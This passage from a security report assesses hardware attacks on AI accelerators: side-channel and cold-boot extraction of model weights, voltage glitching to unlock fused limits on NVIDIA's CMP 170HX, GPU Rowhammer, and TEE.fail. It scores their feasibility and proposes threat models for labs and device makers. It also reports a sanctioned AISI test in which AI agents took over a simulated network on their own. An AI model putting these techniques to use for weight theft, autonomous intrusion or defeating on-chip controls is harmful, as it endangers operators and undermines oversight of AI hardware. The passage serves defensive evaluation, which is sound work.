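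NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. A factory can do this for the robots on its own floor, but a company that sells Jetson-based cameras can't, because it is trying to protect the cameras from the customers who buy them.

Software could also make the attack harder by randomizing the order of the multiplications or by mixing random numbers into the calculation. Both methods slow the computation, and a drone or a car may need results too quickly to use them.

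### Copying the model instead of measuring it

BarraCUDA assumes that the device's software has no flaw that would let the attacker read the weights directly. Many products don't meet that standard. A camera usually keeps its network in a flash memory chip while the power is off. If the file isn't encrypted, the attacker can copy it and obtain the architecture and every weight without error. A network with five million one-byte weights is a 5 MB file, which takes seconds to copy. The attacker may not need to understand the file format, because the copy may run on another device with the same accelerator.

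Phone apps provide the best evidence of how often this works. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular apps and found that 41% of those with machine-learning models didn't protect them at all. They also extracted models from 66% of the apps that used some protection, with fairly simple software techniques. App makers may have improved their protection since then, but it still makes sense for an attacker to try software techniques before physical measurements.

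Encrypting the model file protects the weights only until the device decrypts them for use. If the accelerator shares main memory with the CPU, an owner who gains administrator rights can then copy the weights from that memory. An owner who can't get those rights might use a cold-boot attack, read the memory's wires with an interposer like those researchers have used on servers, or try the chip's test connections. Potluri and Koushanfar point out that an attacker with access to a chip's scan chains, which manufacturers build in to expose its internal state for testing, can use them to steal a model.

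A cold-boot attack on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a USB accelerator, recovered the weights and general structure of its network, according to Kurian and colleagues' review of earlier work. The attacker still had to work out each layer's type and settings. An electromagnetic attack on the same stick recovered only a few weights, from a network that used one bit per weight.

A voltage glitch can also give an attacker the administrator (root) rights needed to copy a model. An attacker with those rights has little reason to measure emissions. In their December 2023 talk *Back in the Driver's Seat*, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob of TU Berlin presented such an attack on the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. They reported that the glitch gave them root access and let them extract code and user data. They also obtained the unique key that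 the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers.

A manufacturer should therefore deal with unencrypted files, open test connections and weak startup checks before defending against electromagnetic attacks such as BarraCUDA. Those attacks matter most once the manufacturer has fixed these easier weaknesses, for example by decrypting the weights only inside the chip.

### Phones

A phone's NPU usually shares a chip with the CPU, the GPU and other parts that add electrical noise, and the owner normally lacks administrator rights. An electromagnetic attack on a phone should therefore be harder than one on a development board, where researchers control the software and can remove the cooling.

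The closest evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from other hardware. Kurian and colleagues note that Google has used the Edge TPU in its Pixel phones as well as on Coral boards, but they attacked only a Coral board. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered a network's inputs from the same accelerator's electromagnetic emissions. They note that edge devices often process sensitive inputs such as medical images and biometric data.

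A phone's owner already has the photographs that its NPU processes, so the threat of stolen inputs comes from someone else who can hold a probe against the phone while it is working. This kind of access might be possible with a shared medical scanner, but it is hard to get with a phone that its owner carries all day.

A weakness in the NPU's control circuits could be easier to exploit than its emissions. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated the module that receives commands in NVDLA, NVIDIA's openly published NPU design. The module accepted all 31 requests they sent without checking the sender's privileges. This doesn't prove that any product is vulnerable, because a chipmaker can put the check in front of this module. A company that builds NVDLA into a chip should confirm that the check is there.

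None of these teams attacked a phone. A threat model for a phone app can cite their work as a reason to keep track of electromagnetic attacks, but the risk that attackers will copy model files is much better documented.

### Harm to one device and harm to every copy

An attacker who glitches a car's driving computer at the wrong moment can endanger the people in and around that car. The attacker has to be present with equipment or leave some in the car, and has to repeat the work for each additional car. The owner has little reason to do this, so the likelier attacker is someone with temporary access, such as a mechanic.

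Owners have a motive to attack their own device when other people rely on its output. For example, a truck driver might want to stop a camera from reporting tiredness to an employer. Even then, covering the lens or feeding the camera recorded video may be easier than making its accelerator compute wrongly.

Stolen secrets can do damage far beyond the device they came from.

| What the attacker takes or causes | Who can suffer |
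|---|---|
| A wrong result during a glitch | Users of that device and people nearby |
| A key unique to one device | Mainly that device's user and any service that trusts the key |
| The model's weights | The manufacturer, and users of every device with the same model |
| The device's program code | Users of every device with the same software, if the code contains a flaw |
| A key shared by all devices | Everyone who relies on that key |

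The Tesla attack exposed both kinds of secret. The key belonged to one computer, so Tesla could in principle block it without affecting other cars. The code was presumably much the same in every car with that model of computer. Someone who reads it might find a flaw that works over the internet, and could then attack cars without touching them. A threat model that gives physical attacks a low priority on the grounds that the attacker can reach only one device leaves out the remote attacks that could follow.

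Stealing a unique key can also harm other people if they trust whatever it signs, as TEE.fail showed with stolen attestation keys. Updating the firmware doesn't always help. Researchers who glitched AMD's server processors extracted secret seeds that let an attacker calculate a chip's attestation keys for every firmware version, including later ones.

Manufacturers can limit this kind of damage by giving each device its own keys that can be blocked individually. They can't do the same for weights, because all the devices need the same working model. They can replace the model in an update, but the thief keeps the old version, which may be nearly as good. If the theft of a model would be disastrous, the safest choice is to run it on the manufacturer's own servers and sell a device that sends requests to them.

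### The mining card with 80 GB of memory

Some owners want to remove a limit rather than copy a model. Earlier in 2023, the Berlin researchers, working with Oleg Drokin, glitched Tesla's entertainment computer, which controls features that Tesla sells separately, such as heated rear seats. In November 2026, a similar attack removed limits from an AI accelerator.

NVIDIA introduced the CMP 170HX in 2021 for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It uses the same GA100 chip as the A100 data-center accelerator, but NVIDIA restricted it to 8 GB of memory and 70 of the chip's 128 streaming multiprocessors. Ernicke reports in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* that the 8 GB version contains five stacks of HBM totaling 80 GB. Chipmakers often disable faulty parts of a chip and sell what remains as a cheaper product. They may also disable working parts so that the cheaper product doesn't compete with the expensive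 one.

Chip makers record these choices in fuses, which are write-once settings on the chip. A hardware researcher who publishes as Kate found that a voltage glitch let an owner write fuses that NVIDIA had locked. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) describes cards with up to 80 GB of usable memory and 120 to 126 working SMs, more than the 108 on an A100.

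The circuit board for the glitch costs $8 to $10, according to Leong's *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* gives the card's price as $2,500, compared with $20,000 for an A100. Ernicke reports that the work involves soldering and one to 48 hours of repeated attempts, and a mistake can leave the card permanently unusable.

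Nine of the ten cards that Kate examined had 80 GB of working memory, and the tenth had 64 GB. This is a count of cards with intact memory, so it doesn't measure how often the procedure destroys a card. Even if the ten cards were a random sample, the true share with 80 GB could plausibly be from about 55% to more than 99%. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a hobbyist who reached 80 GB after nearly 15 hours, with help from AI coding tools. Other owners reported both successes and failures.

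The modified card roughly matches an A100 in memory, but whether it matches one in speed is less certain. In a test of 16-bit arithmetic, a modified card reached 85.9 trillion operations per second, compared with 72.5 trillion for an A100. The test didn't use the chip's tensor cores, which do most of the computation in AI models. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, also cautions that the claim of beating an A100 depends on a single benchmark. Kate ran common language-model software on the modified cards, and her system detected an NVLink connection between two of them. She expects the glitch to unlock MIG and the video decoders too, but hasn't tested them.

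The attack may cost NVIDIA sales, but it doesn't expose anyone's data. It also creates a new kind of fraud, since a seller could pass off a modified card as an A100 to someone buying used hardware. Kate's cards still reported the mining card's identification number, so checking that number is a sensible first test.

### What this means for limits enforced on a chip

Most of the memory was already available without a glitch attack, because a free, reversible driver patch had unlocked 64 GB since the summer. Krohn (2026), in *FACEB13D exploit*, explains that the software method began with a guess at the encryption key for NVIDIA's test firmware, which was a simple rearrangement of a well-known number. The method then exploited a software flaw. Tom's Hardware's article on the software unlock, *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*, put the card's price at $250, a tenth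 of the figure the site gave later.

The software unlock weakened NVIDIA's restriction more than the glitch did, because anyone could download the unlock once one group had found the key and the flaw. The glitch added at most 16 GB and the extra SMs, and it requires each owner to solder a card and risk ruining it.

Having to attack each card separately discourages hobbyists more than organizations. If a company had 1,000 such cards and each took the full 48 hours, it could finish in 40 days with 50 glitching boards, which would cost about $500. It would need technicians and would lose some cards, but at these prices it could accept many failures. A limit can rely on this inconvenience to stop casual users, but not to stop a well-funded company or a government.

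The GA100 attack matters for proposals to build controls into AI chips, such as a switch that disables a chip if its owner breaks an agreement. The attack made the chip misread its settings for a moment, then used the chip's own ability to write fuses. Supporters of such controls can reasonably argue that changing a chip's circuits after manufacture is extremely difficult, but this attack didn't need to change any.

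NVIDIA also made a mistake that other designers can avoid. Kate argues that writing another fuse should only make a chip more restricted, because nobody can practically undo a written fuse. On the GA100, however, some fuses remove restrictions. The attack is therefore strong evidence against this design but weaker evidence against fuses in general. Kate told NVIDIA about the flaw before publishing. NVIDIA can correct the design in new chips, but that doesn't change the cards it has already sold.

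Chips can include sensors that detect sudden voltage changes and shut the chip down. These sensors make attacks harder but don't stop all of them. In a public contest to break the security of Raspberry Pi's RP2350 chip, Kévin Courdesses avoided its glitch detectors by grinding away part of the package and causing a fault with a laser. An owner with spare chips can ruin several while learning to do this.

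Leaving the hardware out is a much stronger limit. NVIDIA also sold a 10 GB version of the mining card, which contains only about 40 GB of HBM. Popular AI reports that an experimental setting made this version appear to have 80 GB, but programs froze or failed when they tried to use more than about 40 GB.

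## Rating whether an attack is feasible

Published attacks on AI accelerators range from a one-minute takeover of a shared GPU to a model-copying attack that would take 60 years on a single GPU. Neither figure shows how likely the attack is in a particular deployment. To judge that, an evaluator has to check whether the experiment's conditions hold there, score the effort the attack takes, and ask who would be able and willing to make that effort.

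### Checking an experiment against a deployment

| Assumption | What to look up | Signs that it doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|
| Same chip and memory | The exact card, its memory type and, if possible, the memory's maker | The paper lists the card, or a close relative, among its failures |
| Sharing mode | The provider's allocation rules; the MPS, MIG or vGPU settings | The researchers put attacker and victim in one virtual machine, or the provider never puts strangers on one chip |
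| ECC | The setting on every card, not just the default | The main results come from cards with ECC off |
| IOMMU | The host's startup settings, which a cloud customer has to ask for | The takeover of the host used a different setting from the rest of the paper |
| Driver version | The version in each virtual machine and on the host; the vendor's security notices | The attack needs a counter or function that a later driver restricts |
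| Known architecture | Whether the model is public or derived from a public one | The attack starts from a list of layers, or picks the victim from a fixed list of models |
| Identical practice device | Whether an outsider can buy or rent the same hardware and load any model on it | The researchers practiced on the same unit they attacked |
| Size of the victim's model | The number of weights and layers | The paper recovers one layer, and its time per weight implies years for the rest |
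| Noise from other work | How many users and requests the chip handles at once | The victim in the test handled one request at a time on an idle machine |
| Detectability | Which errors and restarts the operator records, and who reads the records | The researchers reset or reconfigured something that a real attacker couldn't |

This check requires reading the assumptions behind each experiment as well as the paper's threat model, because the assumptions can change from one experiment to the next. The GPUThor paper by Lin and colleagues begins with an attacker who may share a GPU with a victim, but its takeover with ECC on assumes that the GPU has no other tenants.

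A card's name may not be enough to identify its memory. The same team confirmed that its own A6000 had Samsung chips, but it lacked the permissions to find out who made the memory in the cloud provider's cards. A customer who rents such a card and can't identify its memory should assume it is vulnerable.

If a paper leaves out a setting, it doesn't show whether that setting is safe. Lin and colleagues left MIG out of their GPUBreach paper because it is mainly used on server GPUs with HBM, not because they had found that it stops the attack.

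An attack can also fail on a card even though most of its steps would work there. GPUThor caused no bit flips on the L4 or the A30, but both cards merge repeated memory requests in much the same way as the vulnerable cards, so the method for preventing that merging should work on them too.

When a deployment doesn't match an attack's assumption, the next step is to find out whether the attacker can change the relevant setting. The attacker in *NVBleed* installs an old driver in their own virtual machine, so a new driver in the victim's machine doesn't protect the victim. An ordinary user, however, can't turn ECC off. If nobody knows whether the attacker can change the setting, it is safer to record the assumption as true until somebody has checked.

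Detectability needs particular care because the signals that help an operator detect an attack can also help the attacker. Any user of the tested cards can read the GPU's count of corrected errors. Even if the count were hidden, an attacker could still detect corrections from timing. Lin and colleagues' program took 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5 when the GPU corrected an error.

### How attack-potential scoring works

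The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, rates the difficulty of an attack as a number called its attack potential. European evaluators and chipmakers adapted the method to smartcards in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). The EU's certification scheme uses nearly the same rules.

The points below come from ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a February 2025 draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency. A formal evaluation should instead use the final version, dated December 16, 2025, which is listed on ENISA's web page *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024, last updated December 2025).

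The method rates the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. The first phase, identification, covers creating the attack, demonstrating it and writing step-by-step instructions. The second phase, exploitation, covers a different attacker following those instructions on another unit. Evaluators assign points to each phase and add them together.

| Factor | Level | Finding | Repeating |
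|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
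| | Critical | 6 | 5 |
| | Known to a few individuals | 9 | Not practical |
| Units needed | Under 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialized | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Several bespoke kinds | 7 | 8 |
| Special practice units | Public or not needed | 0 | – |
| | Restricted | 2 | – |
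| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
| | Critical | 9 | – |

A proficient attacker can follow available procedures and adjust their settings, while an expert can create new attacks or adapt old ones. Each piece of equipment is rated by its purchase price, as standard up to €10,000, specialized up to €200,000 and bespoke above that. A practice unit counts as special if it lets an attacker load test software or set the secret in advance.

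A higher total means a harder attack, and a product is only as strong as the easiest attack on it.

| Total | The product resists attackers whose potential is |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating |
| 16–20 | Basic |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic |
| 25–30 | Moderate |
| 31 or more | High |

An attack that takes too long to be useful is rated "not practical", and the product then rates as high regardless of the other points. How long is too long depends on the asset. In ENISA's example, a card's issuer can block that card's key within days of the card's loss, but a key shared by the whole system could still be worth a year's work. Extracting a large model at 20 bits per second would take almost 1,800 years, which is not practical for any asset.

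### Three scores

The scores below are the author's estimates, not the ratings of a certification body. Each cell gives the points for finding the attack, followed by the points for repeating it.

| Factor | GPUThor on a shared A6000, ECC off | TEE.fail by a technician | Full model copy from a Jetson Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 + 0 | 5 + 3 | 5 + 8 |
| Expertise | 5 + 2 | 7 + 4 | 5 + 4 |
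| Knowledge | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Units needed | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 3 + 4 |
| Special practice units | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phase totals | 11 + 4 | 13 + 9 | 13 + 16 |
| Total | 15 | 22 | 29 |
| Product's resistance | No rating | Enhanced-basic | Moderate |

#### GPUThor on a shared A6000

The attacker has a container on the victim's GPU and wants to read the victim's weights. Developing the attack presumably took experts more than a month, but the only equipment they used was a graphics card, which ENISA counts as standard. Repeating the attack takes about a minute. The GPUBreach code that GPUThor builds on is public, and Lin and colleagues planned to release their own code, so a proficient attacker should be able to run the attack.

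The time needed to repeat the attack affects this score most. With ECC on, preparation took about four days, which adds four points and brings the total to 19, a rating of basic. That figure applies only when nobody else is using the GPU, so the attacker's goal would be to control the host rather than steal from another tenant.

With both ECC and the IOMMU on, the attacker needs a triple flip, and the researchers found only one. If finding a usable triple flip on another card took more than four months, the total would be 25, which counts as moderate. ENISA allows the extra points for that much time only when measurements support the estimate. One triple flip is too little evidence, so the rating for this setting should be a range from 19 to 25.

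#### TEE.fail by a technician

In the second case, a technician with administrator rights extracts an attestation key from one server. Creating the attack took knowledge of memory hardware, side channels and operating systems, so the attack gets the points for needing experts in several fields. The equipment cost less than $1,000.

The score allows a day for repeating the attack. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives a time of under 45 minutes for WireTap, the earlier attack on DDR4 memory. A technician working on DDR5 would also have to shut down the server, fit the interposer and prepare the operating system. The researchers have published the interposer's schematics, according to SecurityWeek, but the procedure is complicated enough to require an expert.

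Expertise is the most important factor, accounting for half of the 22 points. If someone sold a finished interposer with working software, a proficient technician could use it, and the total would fall to 20. At the older cost estimate of $170,000, the equipment would have counted as specialized in both phases, and the total would have been 26.

The score also depends on what the victim checks. ENISA awards no points for repeating an attack when the first attack reveals a master key common to every unit. The Intel key belongs to one machine, but if a customer accepts a report from any genuine Intel machine, the thief can use that key to vouch for any number of fake machines until Intel revokes it. By ENISA's reasoning, the attack then scores only the 13 points for finding the attack. If the customer accepts only servers on a named list, the attacker must extract a key from one of those servers.

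Intel (2025) and AMD have chosen to exclude such attacks, but this does not affect the score. New hardware is also unlikely to raise the score soon. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting such attacks, calls waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic.

#### A model copy from an edge board

The third case extends BarraCUDA from the two layers that researchers attacked on a Jetson Nano to the whole network, because ENISA requires an evaluator who has recovered part of a secret to consider how an attacker would get the rest. Collecting and aligning the recordings takes about 12 days, and the analysis would take another 22 days on 1,000 GPUs, so repeating the attack would take over a month. The oscilloscope and electromagnetic probe count as specialized equipment.

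Elapsed time accounts for 13 of the 29 points, more than any other factor. If a better method could copy the network in less than a day, the total would fall to 24. The score also depends on the model's architecture being public. If only a few teams at the manufacturer knew it, obtaining it would add up to four points, or the attacker would first have to recover it from the chip's emissions.

The practice board adds no points because anyone can buy a Jetson and load a network with known weights. If the target were a locked camera with the same chip, ENISA would call the development board a "sibling product", meaning a similar product with fewer protections or more functions. The board would then add two points if it weren't publicly known as a possible substitute.

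For comparison, Thiebeauld (2015) scored an attack that uses statistical analysis to extract an encryption key from a secure chip. The listed points add up to 26, with 17 for finding the attack and 9 for repeating it. Six of those points are for critical knowledge of the chip, which the Jetson attack doesn't need. Repeating the key extraction took less than a day, but a key is much smaller than a neural network, which has millions of weights to recover.

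The score of 29 would be misleading for a camera that stores its model in an unencrypted file. Copying the file might score 4 points for finding the method (under a day, with a proficient attacker and standard equipment) and 4 for repeating it (under an hour, with the same skill and equipment). The camera's resistance to model theft would therefore be 8, however hard the electromagnetic attack is.

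Attackers also have easy alternatives to hardware attacks in data centers. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than the mathematical attacks in academic papers, which tend to ignore operating conditions. They describe how, in late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework. The package stole user names, settings and files from machines that installed it. Malicious code inside a model server could read the weights without flipping any bits, so an evaluator should rate the feasibility of a poisoned package alongside that of GPUThor.

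### Who can afford an attack

Attack potential describes the attack rather than the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), a report from the US research organization RAND, defines five levels of operational capacity (OC) for attackers, based on the people, time and money they can devote to one operation.

| Level | Typical attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
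| OC2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | A leading state hacking group on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| OC5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

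The higher levels also have more infrastructure to work with, and states can draw on legal cover and intercepted communications.

An OC1 attacker could repeat GPUThor on a card with ECC off if the attack code is public and the attacker can run it on the victim's GPU. Developing a comparable attack is harder, but an OC3 group could probably do it, since four researchers at one university created GPUThor by building on their earlier work.

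An amateur (OC1) could afford the equipment used in TEE.fail but couldn't walk into a data center. Outsiders at this level can realistically attack only servers they own, such as those they run on blockchain networks that anyone can join. In a guarded data center, the attack becomes realistic at OC3, which includes insiders.

The Jetson copy also belongs at OC3, because the estimated $160,000 for GPU time alone is far beyond an OC2 budget. That cost could fall quickly if computing became cheaper or the analysis more efficient, but cheaper computing would not help an outsider reach a server's memory sockets.

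RAND designed its scale for the theft of valuable model weights, so it fits some other goals poorly. Someone who wants to crash a competitor's service or read one person's prompts may choose an easier target and need a much smaller operation. A threat model should therefore state both the highest attacker level it covers and the lowest attack score it accepts. OpenPRoT is an open-source project that secures computer startup. Its *Threat Model* bases its attacker profile on the smartcard guidance, but the profile includes every skill level from layman to expert and every class of equipment up to bespoke, so a buyer can't tell where the protection ends.

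### What the scores leave out

A score can become outdated within months. When evaluators first rate a new technique, they count the time and expertise needed to develop it, but those points no longer count once certification bodies decide that the technique is established. For a deployment, it is therefore better to consider the points for developing an attack and for repeating it separately. If the attack's code and instructions are already public, the points for repeating it are the better guide. These are 4 for GPUThor, 9 for TEE.fail and 16 for the Jetson copy.

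Falling equipment prices have a similar effect. Mao (2025) gives a score of 28, or moderate, to a voltage-glitch attack that makes a device accept forged firmware. Seven of those points are for equipment. The board that glitched NVIDIA's mining card cost $8 to $10. ENISA's smartcard guidance already classifies a glitching workstation as standard equipment, which adds only three points across both phases.

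The score does not measure motive or the harm an attack would do. Two cameras with the same chip get the same score, even if one counts parking spaces and the other guards an embassy. A related criticism comes from within GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and TEEs. O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs a group of attack specialists there, notes in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* that risk analysis is not really a factor in the method. Smartcards often contain keys shared by many cards, so one successful attack can be a disaster. For a connected device with a unique key, the greater danger is an attack that spreads easily to other devices.

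The smartcard rules also assume that the attacker can buy the product and study it without a time limit. That is realistic for a Jetson board but not for a rented GPU, where the attacker has to be assigned the same card as the victim, or for a technician, who may have only a few minutes alone with a server. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) is probably a better starting point for servers. It covers devices with protected enclosures and adds a factor called window of opportunity. An evaluator shouldn't simply add that factor's points to a smartcard total, because the two methods use different tables. Neither the smartcard total nor the three scores above reflect the chance that someone notices the attack.

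Scoring the steps of a chained attack separately can make them look independent when one step supplies what another needs. For example, TEE.fail requires administrator rights on the host. If a technician can get those rights through a software flaw, the evaluator has to score the software exploit and TEE.fail together. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2020) forbids scoring the steps separately and adding up the results.

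That rule prevents double counting, but it can make long chains look too easy. O'Donoghue describes an attack on Qualcomm's TEE that combined four flaws, each worth 6 to 8 points in the identification phase. Adding them would give 24 to 32 points. Under the official rule, expertise and equipment count only once, so the chain scores only a few points more than a single flaw. Yet O'Donoghue points out that most flaws are not exploitable, and that successful remote attacks on TEEs are rare and almost always need several flaws. The threat model should therefore show the total score next to its list of steps.

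### Whether AI tools make these attacks easier

There is still little direct evidence on how AI agents affect an attack's feasibility. O'Donoghue lists them as a "new topic" among the factors in how long it takes to find a flaw and build an exploit, but doesn't assign them any points.

The hobbyist who unlocked 80 GB on NVIDIA's mining card in nearly 15 hours had help from AI coding tools, which shows that AI can assist with a real hardware attack. The case doesn't show how much time or skill the tools saved, because nobody repeated the work without them, and the attack's inventor had already shown that the attack was possible. Lin and colleagues report using AI models only to polish the paper's language, so GPUThor provides no evidence either way.

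Many side-channel attacks use machine learning to interpret measurements. *PAGE404*, for example, used classifiers to recognize language models. This differs from using an AI agent to plan an attack or write its code.

AI agents should help most with software, which makes up much of the work in all three scored attacks. They can adapt published code to a new driver, modify an operating system or write the analysis for millions of recordings. They can't make a memory bank flip its bits sooner, shorten the 10 days of recording on the Jetson or give an outsider access to a server room.

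An evaluator can test how much this matters by assuming that AI lets a proficient attacker do everything that now takes an expert. GPUThor with ECC off then falls from 15 points to 12, TEE.fail from 22 to 15, and the Jetson copy from 29 to 24. TEE.fail falls most because it needs experts in several fields. Its new score of 15 is probably too low for now, because someone still has to build the interposer and make it work inside a server. But a provider that relies on the attack's complexity to deter its own technicians should plan for that protection to weaken, and control who can open a server and who can change its operating system.

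## Which attackers each kind of victim should plan for

A vulnerable A6000 is an urgent problem for a company that shares one with strangers, but irrelevant to a lab that uses only HBM servers. In most deployments, an attacker could also reach the same goal through software or by bribing an employee. The main exceptions are shared workstation cards, where the hardware attack only requires running a program, and devices that the attacker owns.

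| Victim | Realistic attacker | Goal most at risk | Leave out for now | First measures | Finding that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab on dedicated HBM servers | An insider, or hackers with a stolen login | Copying the weights | Co-tenant timing attacks; Rowhammer | Restrict access to the weights and outgoing data; turn on confidential computing; log every server opening | Ordinary code that flips bits on an HBM GPU |
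| Company renting shared workstation GPUs | Another customer, or an intruder in a container | Reading or changing everything on the GPU | Probes and interposers; leaks that only identify the model | Rent a whole GPU; otherwise turn on ECC and the IOMMU and update the driver | Independent tests showing that a new driver or card stops page-table attacks |
| Customer relying on confidential computing | An operator who controls both the host and the building | Reading data after forging attestation | Opening the GPU package | Accept only listed machines in known buildings; check model files | A version of TEE.fail that needs no physical access, or CPUs that withstand interposers |
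| Maker shipping a model in a device | A competitor who buys the device | Copying the model | Recovering all the weights from emissions | Encrypt the model file; close test connections; protect startup | Recovery of a whole commercial network within days |
| People whose safety depends on the device | Someone who exploits a software flaw remotely | Causing a dangerous error | Strangers who glitch the chip during use | Check results independently; sign updates and install them quickly | A hidden circuit in an accelerator already on sale |
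| Chipmaker or government relying on limits in chips | An owner with many chips | Removing the limit | Attackers who don't own the chip; rewiring its circuits | Leave the restricted hardware out; pay outsiders to attack the limit before launch | A limit that survives years of well-funded attacks |

### What software routes cost

On November 29, 2026, an attacker broke into a container at NHN Cloud's data center in Gwangju, South Korea, through a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver. *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”* (이, 2026) reports that some customers' virtual servers on an affected hypervisor had communicated with outside addresses. NHN Cloud had not found any leak of personal data by December 7. *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (KBY Technologies, 2026) also reports malicious code on some hypervisors. NHN Cloud had not identified the flaw or explained how the attacker got from the container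 to the hypervisors.

An attacker who controls a hypervisor can see as much of the customers' memory as the provider's administrators can. Unlike Rowhammer, an attack that exploits a driver flaw can work on every machine with the same driver, whatever its memory, but NVIDIA can also fix the flaw with an update.

Breaking into a network has become much cheaper. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which AI agents tried to take over a simulated company network without human help. AISI had given the network strong security controls and had not planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, with the fastest run costing about $50. The previous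 model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, since 0.78¹² is about 5%. Even if a real network were harder and only one attempt in ten succeeded, each success would cost roughly $1,680.

The test favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. AISI also built the network to resemble a company's rather than an AI lab's, so the result doesn't show that an agent could reach a lab's weights.

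Some hardware attacks cost about as much as software attacks. At an assumed rental price of $1 an hour, the four days of preparation that GPUThor needs on an A6000 with ECC would cost $96. TEE.fail requires up to $1,000 of equipment and physical access to the server, but copying a whole network from a Jetson board would take an estimated $160,000 of computing time. The bigger advantage of software attacks is that the attacker can try many targets from anywhere, without sharing the victim's card or getting into the victim's building.

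Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which AI models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the "Elite" challenges, the most difficult category. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI can enforce safeguards on models that run on its own servers, but nobody can enforce them on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and later tests showed a smaller gap. If the 2025 gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, an open-weight model would match its hacking ability between about May and September 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the leading models'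 more recent jumps.

### A frontier lab on dedicated servers

For a lab that doesn't share its servers, the people most likely to steal the weights are those who can reach them through the lab's own systems. The lab has no other tenants who could spy on it from the same GPU, and nobody has published a Rowhammer attack on GPUs that use HBM.

A frontier lab is the victim most likely to face the state groups at the top of RAND's scale, so it should inspect its servers for added equipment, even though stolen logins are the more likely problem. An engineer with permission to read the weights can copy them as a file, and so can anyone who steals that engineer's login. Tapping an unencrypted PCIe link takes far more effort, but a state might attempt it if the lab had blocked the easier methods.

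A limit on outgoing data helps against both kinds of theft if the thief has to send the weights over the network. Suppose a model has a trillion one-byte weights, and a server produces 10,000 two-byte tokens per second, or 20 kilobytes. If the server can't send data faster than that, extracting the full terabyte takes 579 days. An attacker who controls 100 of these servers needs about six days, so the lab also has to limit and monitor their combined traffic.

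Labs that rent dedicated servers still share the data center with other customers. Jain and colleagues warn that another customer's machine might reach the lab's servers over the management network, or that another customer's GPU might be on the same NVLink fabric. They cite the backdoor in XZ Utils, a common compression tool, as an example of how such an attack could begin, because a single compromised package opened a path to otherwise isolated machines. The lab should require its provider to separate both networks from other customers.

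CloakLM, the defense that Jain and colleagues propose, scatters a model's weights across GPU memory so that a thief who captures raw data can't easily put the pieces in order. It needs no new hardware and hardly slows the model down. The researchers aim only to make theft harder. CloakLM doesn't protect against someone who has taken over the host's operating system, so it would help a lab that is worried about hardware taps but not one whose administrator passwords have leaked.

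The lab can leave Rowhammer out of its threat model only while it controls who runs programs on its GPUs. If it lets customers or AI agents run their own GPU code on the servers that hold its best model, a new attack on HBM would immediately put that model's weights at risk. Running such code on separate servers would greatly reduce that risk.

### A company renting shared workstation GPUs

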